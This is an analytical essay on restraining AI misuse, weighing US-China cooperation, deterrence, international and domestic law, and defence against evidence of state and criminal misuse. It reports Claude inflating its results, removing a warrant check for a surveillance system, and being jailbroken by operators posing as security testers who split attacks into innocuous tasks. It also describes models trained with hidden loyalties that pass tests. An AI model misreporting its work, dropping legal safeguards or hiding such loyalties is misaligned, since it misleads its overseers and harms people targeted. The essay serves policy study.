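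The second way is to give AI systems a secret loyalty. The head of a company, or a few engineers, could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve them when an opportunity came. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The army might buy these systems years later without knowing about the loyalty.

The third way is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government project might control a model that is far better than any other at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons. They could run thousands of copies at once before outsiders knew what the model could do. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a short lead could grow large enough to give a group this advantage within months.

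These three dangers can reinforce one another, since people with exclusive access are well placed to build in a secret loyalty. A coup could also begin without troops in the street, with a head of government using AI over several years to find pretexts for emergency powers, spy on opponents and weaken the courts.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for each danger. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup and let outside experts search them for hidden loyalties. Military systems would have to obey the law rather than one person, and would come from several suppliers so that a single compromised model could not control the whole force. Developers would also tell several public bodies what their best models can do.

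This argument concerns technology that mostly does not exist yet. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and an army that buys many drones still depends on thousands of people to arm, repair and launch them. The first danger would also change less in China, where the army already swears loyalty to the Communist Party rather than the state.

The third danger complicates joint restraint, because keeping the weights of the best models secret stops a gang from downloading them but leaves those models in the hands of a few companies and officials. A ban on publishing weights would be safer if outsiders oversaw the people who still had access. The overseers could include a legislative committee and independent experts able to test the same models.

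### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the two powers' fear of each other as a restraint. The proposal is modeled on mutual assured destruction, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government would not try to use AI to dominate everyone else because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

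AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that MAIM does not depend mainly on retaliation. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, while a government practising MAIM has to act beforehand.

If American spies learned that a Chinese laboratory was about to train a model that might disable American nuclear forces, Washington could first try covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training run to make the model worse. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre or its power supply with a cyberattack and, as a last resort, with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want each government to make this escalation ladder clear in advance, so that the other does not mistake sabotage for the start of a war. They also propose improving cyberattacks to make missile strikes unnecessary.

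MAIM appeals to people who think a treaty is out of reach, because neither government has to trust the other or promise anything. It also treats the United States as a possible offender, which most arguments for an American lead do not. But it requires each government to know when the other has crossed a line. That is much harder to detect than a missile launch, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside much like one training a translation program.

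According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), nobody knows how serious a provocation an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, or whether companies and scientists would be lawful targets if the army used their models. The paper warns that a country that was behind might strike if a few months' lead seemed decisive.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if key people on both sides already believe in it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) A general who has never heard of the doctrine will see an attack on his country's data centre as simply an attack. The paper also argues that any such deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods would keep making dangerous projects easier, and that it could concentrate power and so make an AI-enabled coup more likely.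 But it accepts that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of war.

Another dispute is about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that bidding for total dominance is the act of aggression and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. That is plausible if the target was making such a bid. But under MAIM the attacker decides whether the target was doing so, usually on secret evidence, and the country that loses a data centre is unlikely to accept that judgement.

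### Judging an ambiguous attack

Leaders would have to make these judgements quickly and with poor information. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told it. NonZero uses the case to introduce a worse, hypothetical one, in which a criminal uses an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid, commentators hostile to China blame Beijing on weak evidence, and the president shuts down Chinese grids in return. China then retaliates, and the cyberattacks escalate into a war with missiles.

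Two people NonZero calls influential thought this unlikely. Shashank Joshi of The Economist replied that the United States probably wouldn't wrongly blame China for an attack of this kind, and that retaliation tends to stay limited even when a government makes such a mistake. The other, an unnamed person who works on AI policy, said officials would not jump to conclusions. NonZero answers that both assume honest and competent intelligence agencies and a president who listens to them. It does not expect such a war within a year or two, but thinks even a small chance justifies a serious effort to prevent one.

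The column discusses an attack by a criminal, not MAIM, but its argument applies even more strongly to MAIM. If both governments were known to be preparing sabotage, every unexplained failure at a data centre would look suspicious. The cause might be a faulty cooling system, a gang, a runaway agent or the rival government. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's willingness to sabotage to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack. But a government that covertly sabotages a training run wants the damage to look like an accident, so its rival would have reason to suspect sabotage even when a failure really was accidental.

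The accused government could use the incident channel to deny responsibility, but the denial would be hard to believe if it had announced that it sabotages AI projects.

### Whether states are easier to restrain

Supporters of joint restraint can accept that the major powers could do the most harm and still want to deal with non-state actors first. A state has territory, leaders who want to survive, and an economy that depends on other countries, so its rivals can threaten it and bargain with it. Threats of retaliation cannot deter a terrorist who expects to die in his own attack, and he may want nothing that a government could offer.

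The nuclear record gives this reply some support. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports no known case of accidental war, and says that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. It quotes the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter's observation that the threat of mutual destruction gave both superpowers every reason to make accidental war less likely. But it warns that automated systems could leave leaders with fewer options in a crisis, so the past record may be too optimistic a guide to a world with military AI.

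Deterrence between states also depends on keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from other actors. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires restricting such capabilities to "rational actors". Otherwise a terrorist group could stage the kind of disguised attack that Chan describes. So even someone who fears a war between the United States and China most has a reason to want joint restraint.

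But the reply is much weaker for harm that governments do at home. Nuclear weapons may deter China and the United States from attacking each other, but they don't protect a Uyghur whose own government tracks him with facial recognition. He cannot retaliate, and other governments seldom risk much for another country's citizens. The reply also exaggerates the difference between states and gangs. Arrests can deter most gangs if some government is willing to make them, so those who can't be deterred are a smaller group, mostly terrorists and lone attackers.

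Measures against that smaller group differ in how much power they would give governments over everyone else. Screening orders for genetic material would give them little, because few people order it and hardly anyone needs it for political dissent. A trust adjudicator in every device would give them a great deal. Sharing information about suspicious accounts falls in between. Washington and Beijing could catch some gangs without identifying ordinary users if they exchanged only the patterns that attackers leave behind, as Chan proposes. If they also exchanged names and logs, Beijing could describe an exiled dissident as a hacker and ask an American company, through Washington, for everything he had typed.

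## The case for relying on other countries, domestic law and defence

People who distrust both governments look for restraints that don't depend on a bargain between them. Other countries can agree on rules and press Washington and Beijing to accept them. Any country can place legal duties on AI developers and on suppliers an attacker might buy from. Hospitals, banks and software makers can also protect themselves, whoever the attacker is. Most supporters of these measures don't object to US-China talks but don't want to wait for the results.

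### Rules that many countries share

An agreement among most of the world's governments would leave attackers fewer places to find an unrestricted model than a deal between only the US and China. It could also include countries that shelter hackers.

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss rules, with companies and campaigners taking part. Neither body can make rules, so they can restrain a bad actor only if governments act on the Panel's reports or the Dialogue's discussions.

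The panel's first report, published in the summer of 2026, notes that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks and warns that novices may be able to use it for fraud and disinformation, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The report also finds that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A shared scientific body is most useful to those countries, which would otherwise have to rely on what developers tell them.

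The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and will hold its second in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies its main difficulty: including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was blunter. She called agreement among the 193 member states "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

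The United States opposes both bodies. In February 2026 it forced a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China's representative wanted the panel to concentrate on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. Both countries attended the Geneva meeting, but Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, found them reluctant to make commitments.

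China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 37 members. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but Xinhua's report mentions no duty on members to test models or pursue criminals. Russia's membership could matter because many criminal hackers work from there, but only if WAICO asked its members to make arrests.

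The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or help anyone do. A short list of prohibitions is easier to negotiate than a full set of rules, but someone has to enforce it. Governments had announced no such agreement by early December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since urged nations to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press for them.

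Of the wider international agreements, the UN Convention against Cybercrime deals most directly with criminals, though it isn't about AI. Greminger, who considers most international work on AI "disjointed and reactive", cites the convention as proof that divided governments can still cooperate. Countries that join must make hacking a crime and help one another obtain evidence, whichever tools the hacker used. China signed the convention when it opened for signature in October 2025, but the United States did not. Human rights groups object that governments could use it to demand data on critics, which is also a danger of sharing logs with Beijing.

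### What middle powers can withhold

Middle powers are countries with some influence over AI, but less than the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the two on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise them.

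The most ambitious joint effort by other countries so far came from the leaders of Finland and Norway in September 2026. Twenty-two political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Kenya, endorsed their two-page text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They ask developers to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluations, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Several of these measures would help against outside attackers as well as runaway AI. But the call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

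Some middle powers could back such requests with pressure because they make things the AI industry cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Japan supplies other chip-making equipment and South Korea dominates advanced memory, as The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* points out. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby advises European leaders to build up such choke points instead of trying to make everything themselves. He gives the British company Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly all smartphones, as another example.

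Mallaby sees choke points mainly as a way for Europe to secure its supply of AI models, but the countries that control them could also use them to demand safety rules. If the Netherlands and Japan refused to sell new chipmaking machines to any factory that makes chips for developers who publish dangerous weights, those developers would have to choose between publishing and getting enough chips. The threat would work slowly, because factories could keep running the machines they already have. It would also have less effect on China, which already can't buy ASML's best machines because the Dutch stopped licensing them under American pressure. And it would invite retaliation. Washington could withhold the American-made light sources inside ASML's machines, and Beijing could restrict exports of minerals that are mostly refined in China.

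Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report. Many analysts cited in the Greek article doubt that a global standards body would achieve much without American and Chinese support. The article describes the countries pressing hardest for rules as mostly users of AI, not makers. They therefore have a legitimate interest in safety but few frontier developers of their own to regulate.

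Washington's alternative is Pax Silica, a group of countries it founded in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies from "hostile actors". They plan a working group on AI security and resilience (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Some of that work might also make it harder for criminals to steal model weights. But the declaration concerns acquisitions that would give someone a military, intelligence or economic advantage over the signatories, which fits a rival government better than an ordinary criminal.

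Beijing sounds friendlier to other countries, partly because it needs them more. Its foreign ministry answered the declaration by opposing "exclusive groupings". Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* (2026) welcomes regional rules, such as those Southeast Asian countries are coordinating, as a "third path", but warns against making them too strict. Very strict rules could also keep Chinese models out of those markets.

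The two blocs make it harder for middle powers to act together. The US State Department has said that countries can't be trusted members of Pax Silica while engaging in "initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within weeks. In November, Australia and Singapore signed the American declaration and then agreed to keep working with Beijing on AI. A country that needs chips from one power and affordable models from the other will hesitate to threaten either. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

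Mallaby's proposal depends on China, which limits what middle powers can do. He thinks preventing the spread of dangerous models to criminals and rogue states is more urgent than keeping ahead of China, and would accept some loosening of chip controls in return for Beijing's help. Europe can support such a bargain and perhaps pay for part of it, but it can't deliver China's cooperation.

### What domestic law already requires

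National governments don't need anyone's permission to regulate developers that operate in their markets. Three sets of rules in force in 2026 affect misuse, though not all in the same way.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the widest duties on frontier developers. Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and protect the models against theft. Companies that sign the code of practice explaining these duties agree to assess risks including whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and in many cases to use outside evaluators. The Act covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, and since August 2026 the European Commission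 has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act also applies to the largest open-weight models, but doesn't ban publishing them.

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and relies more on openness. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and keep to what they publish. These risks include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and attacks carried out by AI without meaningful human oversight. Developers must report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require developers to undergo independent audits or verify their customers' identities. A Texas law that took effect the same month forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the aim of encouraging crime.

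China places the most direct duty on AI companies to act against users who break the law. Under rules from 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public that finds a user breaking the law must warn the user, limit the service or close the account, and must also keep records and tell the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' identities before letting them publish. Supporters of joint restraint want these kinds of customer checks and misuse reports. But the same duty helps officials find peaceful critics. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a hacker in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model.

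The three systems would treat the same attack differently. If a criminal rented an AI agent and used it to shut down one hospital, the Chinese duty would apply because the user had broken the law. The European duty would probably apply too if patients were seriously harmed. The Californian one might not, because the law generally defines catastrophic harm from misuse as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In the European Union, the hospital would also have to report the attack, because the NIS2 directive requires important organisations to send a first warning within 24 hours of a significant cyber incident. Rules like this also cover attacks that use open-weight models.

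No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. This also weakens the channel with Beijing for AI incidents.

American companies have instead promised the White House, in a non-binding accord, to find and fix safety problems, though Delo notes that the accord sets no deadline for telling regulators. On 3 December, Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors could help against criminals if they test whether a determined user can get round a model's safeguards, but would help much less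 if they only check a company's paperwork.

Mallaby wants a federal authority to test frontier models before release and block dangerous ones, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Such an authority would need much more money than the government now spends on testing. Delo puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

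China has more legal power over its companies but spreads supervision across several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of its best specialists work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. Even so, Delo reports that officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. If Beijing limited releases for its own reasons, it would achieve much of what supporters of joint restraint hope to negotiate.

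Domestic law can also require DNA suppliers to screen orders, which means checking each one against a list of dangerous sequences and checking the buyer. In an experiment reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 sent them. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Science* in 2025. They used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them, then worked with the software's makers to fix it. The updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

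These results make a good case for compulsory screening with regular tests, which the United States still lacks. The European Commission proposed it in December 2025. If only one country requires screening, a buyer can still order from a laxer supplier abroad, so screening works best when most countries with DNA suppliers require it. These countries do not need to trust one another much, because each can test its own suppliers with disguised orders.

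### Making attacks fail

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for defence in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that nonproliferation, or trying to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, is a poor basis for AI policy. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. A restriction therefore has to hold in every country and against ever more people, and a single failure exposes everyone who relied on it.

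Narayanan and Kapoor also think such restrictions would do harm even if they worked. Licences and limits on open models would leave fewer companies making AI. If most of the economy then depended on two or three models, a flaw in one could spread throughout it. Defenders would also have less access to useful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb attacks and recover from them. Besides stronger defences, they want governments to collect better evidence, hire technical experts and keep the market competitive.

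Their example of misuse is a fraudulent email. Someone asks a model to write a persuasive message to a company's customers. The model can't tell whether he is a salesman or a thief, because the words may be identical and he can add a dangerous link later. The email provider can judge better because it sees the sender's address, the link and thousands of similar messages. Browsers can block the fake website, and banks can delay a suspicious payment. These defences work no matter which model wrote the email. They are also part of services people already use, so they don't require anything like a trust adjudicator inside every AI system.

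The argument is most convincing for software, where developers can use the same AI skills as attackers to find flaws first. Firefox's developers, for example, fixed flaws with the help of Mythos. But hospitals can be slow to install patches. Microsoft issued one in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry malware exploited two months later, yet the attack still disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Now that attackers can use AI to turn a published patch into a working attack, hospitals have less time to install it.

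Governments can make this less likely. Since January 2025 the European Union has required financial firms to manage and test the security of their systems, and the most important firms must have testers attack their live systems at least every three years. Hospitals need similar tests, along with offline copies of patient records and practice in working on paper. Many hospitals can't easily replace an old scanner whose software no longer gets fixes. So money and staff matter more here than any agreement about AI, and poorer countries will need help with both.

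Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a similar position in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He argued that people should develop protective technologies faster than ones that help someone attack or dominate others. His examples include secure software, air filtration, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, and early detection of new diseases. He also pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains have made it hard to conquer without making it a threat to anyone else. An air filter protects everyone in the room, so people can install one without first agreeing on who the bad actors are. This is the main attraction of defence for people who fear both governments.

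But defence may be too slow against a disease. Suppose an outbreak doubles every week and officials notice it at 100 cases. Vaccine researchers hope to produce a first vaccine for a new disease within 100 days, or roughly 14 weeks. By then there would be about 1.6 million cases, or 12,800 if masks and clean air had slowed the doubling to every two weeks. Broad protections therefore give vaccine makers time, and they work without anyone knowing the germ in advance. But the first Covid-19 vaccine with large-scale trial results took about 11 months, and refitting schools, trains and offices would take years. A terrorist could also release a pathogen in many places at once or choose one that spreads before people fall ill.

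Other supporters of open AI have noticed the problem. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that wide access to powerful AI creates a "balance of power" in which law-abiding users can outmatch attackers. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute notes in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats. Wroe thinks this exception casts doubt on the whole strategy, including its use against hacking. That overstates the problem a little, because software makers can release a fix in days and vaccine makers can't. But Wroe is right that a stable balance might come only after a period of serious attacks.

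The exception for biology is the best argument for combining defence with some nonproliferation. Even Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralised defence, moved in that direction in January 2025. He suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if defence and legal liability weren't enough. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. This fallback would require the consent of the US and China.

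For ordinary cybercrime, defence and domestic law should take priority over joint restraint, because they can start now and still work after a model has spread. The case for joint restraint is stronger where a single successful attack could kill very large numbers of people before anyone could respond.

| | Joint restraint | Wider international action | Domestic law | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
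| Actors reached | People who need a new American or Chinese model; few who already have a capable one | Criminals in participating countries, if those countries make arrests | Developers and suppliers in the market, and customers they can identify | Anyone who attacks a protected target, including governments and runaway agents |
| Speed | Warnings could start within months; limits on models may take years | Joint statements take weeks; binding rules usually take years | Existing duties apply now; new laws often take a year or more | Software repairs take days or weeks; better hospitals and buildings take years |
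| Need for trust | High, especially for sharing warnings and limiting releases | Moderate, because others can help verify compliance | Low between countries, but citizens must trust their own government | Low, though sharing details of unrepaired flaws needs more |
| Power over the major powers | Only what they agree to impose on themselves | Weak, apart from pressure through chip equipment and other supplies | Foreign regulators can fine their companies, but have little hold over their armies | Can't punish them, but makes their cyberattacks harder |

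## Whether states or non-state actors do more harm with AI

US-China cooperation would restrain gangs and terrorists but leave governments free to use AI much as they do now. Its value therefore depends on how much of the harm non-state actors cause. So far, governments account for most of the known surveillance and military killing with AI, and criminals for most of the known fraud. Both use AI to hack. The only evidence on the worst harms, such as a man-made epidemic, comes from experiments and forecasts.

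Most public evidence of misuse comes from AI companies, which can see what their customers type. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", because the company picked the most notable ones, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. The choice of cases probably also makes America's rivals look worse. Anthropic doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran, so it has grounds to investigate and ban users there whatever they are doing. None of the report's surveillance or weapons cases involves the US government.

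### Hacking

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The operators gave Claude a target and claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the target's network, wrote code to exploit its flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person stepped in mainly to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator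 for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic identified the group as Chinese, and it doesn't put a value on what the victims lost. It is therefore better evidence of how such attacks work than of how much damage a state has done.

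Within a year, criminals were working in much the same way. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes hackers it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. After breaking into a software company, they stole data from roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, they used a single stolen access token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

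One person can now do a great deal of damage. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets he tracked. He then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to the political movement he was targeting.

A Russian group, which Anthropic links to the state, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system.

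The criminals in these cases probably harmed more people, while the Russian group took information that could get people killed in a war. There is no agreed way to add these harms together. But the cases support the claim that AI helps small groups most. Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes state hackers from criminals better than skill does. The attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, which also supports the argument for better defence.

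Some hackers can't be classed as either state or non-state actors. Anthropic traced one espionage campaign to a group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. One member had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group scouted foreign government networks and gathered material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, but the break-ins its members carried out by hand all targeted victims in China. They could have been working for the state, hoping to impress it, or stealing for themselves. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian lists the difficulty of identifying the attacker among the things that make AI misuse dangerous. That difficulty also makes any count by type of attacker unreliable.

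Laboratory tests measure what a model could do for an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has models attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. With a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos had finished all 32 in three of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, so a well-defended company would be harder to take over. The tests also can't show whether a spy agency or a gang would gain more from a model, because it can do the same work for either.

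Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos, so the attackers in its 2026 report used weaker models. If an open-weight model as capable as Mythos appears, past cases will be a poor guide to what gangs can do.

### Fraud and propaganda

Criminals, rather than states, appear to commit most AI-enabled fraud. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the profiles talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy credits to keep talking. The studio also paid real people to make video calls so that users would believe the fake profiles were real. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reports that OpenAI has banned accounts used for romance scams and fake legal services.

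Not everything such gangs steal can be blamed on AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. If a gang would have stolen $8 million without AI and steals $10 million with it, AI has added $2 million of harm, though statistics on "AI-enabled fraud" would usually count all $10 million.

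Governments have an advantage in propaganda because they own broadcasters. Anthropic found that most of the covert propaganda it uncovered reached few real people. A French advertising agency, for example, ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but they drew little response. Operations did best when state media spread the material. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write stories for a radio station, which broadcast them daily as local journalism. Anthropic could measure how far the stories travelled but not whether they changed anybody's mind.

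### Surveillance and war

In nearly all of Anthropic's surveillance cases, the operators were state-aligned organisations. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At his request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes a report on any phone number. The finished system runs on local AI models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

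In China, an office that monitors religious groups used Claude to do work that had once taken several teams of analysts. A police academy student used Claude to write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers coercive questioning and close monitoring. In Iran, one organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. Anthropic's report rarely shows what happened to the people on such lists. But a government can arrest them, whereas a criminal with the same list could usually only blackmail or defraud them.

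Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A researcher whom it links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences built software that ranks which radars and missile sites to attack first. Partway through the project, he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Two cases involve people outside any recognised government. A small team of Russian freelancers worked on a drone swarm designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. In northern Yemen, which an armed movement controls, a weapons cell used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong.

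As far as is publicly known, armies have killed far more people with the help of AI than criminals or terrorists have. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker link Israel's AI targeting systems to many civilian deaths in Gaza. It is unknown how many of those people would have survived without the systems, since Israel would still have been bombing.

### Terrorism

The public cases of attackers using AI are few and mostly primitive. A soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Investigators found that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had asked an AI chat program similar questions. The FBI called the clinic bombing terrorism but said the Las Vegas explosion appeared to be a suicide. Supporters of Islamic State have used AI to produce news bulletins with artificial presenters. None of these cases goes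 beyond propaganda and planning advice, and a library or search engine could have supplied much of the advice.

Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, warns that terrorists could use self-guiding drones or get expert help in making biological weapons. These forecasts may still be right, but people who look only for such attacks could miss what terrorists already do with AI. HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats* reports a similar warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The center's brief describes groups using AI to recruit, spread propaganda and keep themselves running.

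Part of the problem is that nobody is required to count terrorist uses of AI separately. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism online, notes that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act doesn't list terrorism as a separate risk. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for criminal misuse without naming terrorism, and the main American risk framework doesn't mention it. None of the seven areas of misuse in Anthropic's report is terrorism.

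### Biology

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted tasks like those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy and that isn't known to cause disease.

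The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group the procedures or told them which materials they needed. The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

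Only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty still included no benefit.

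The AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial doesn't show what current AI can do, because it used models from mid-2025. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its models from that period could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. A newer model that got the DNA sequences right would remove one of the participants' obstacles, but they would still need the manual skill to do the lab work.

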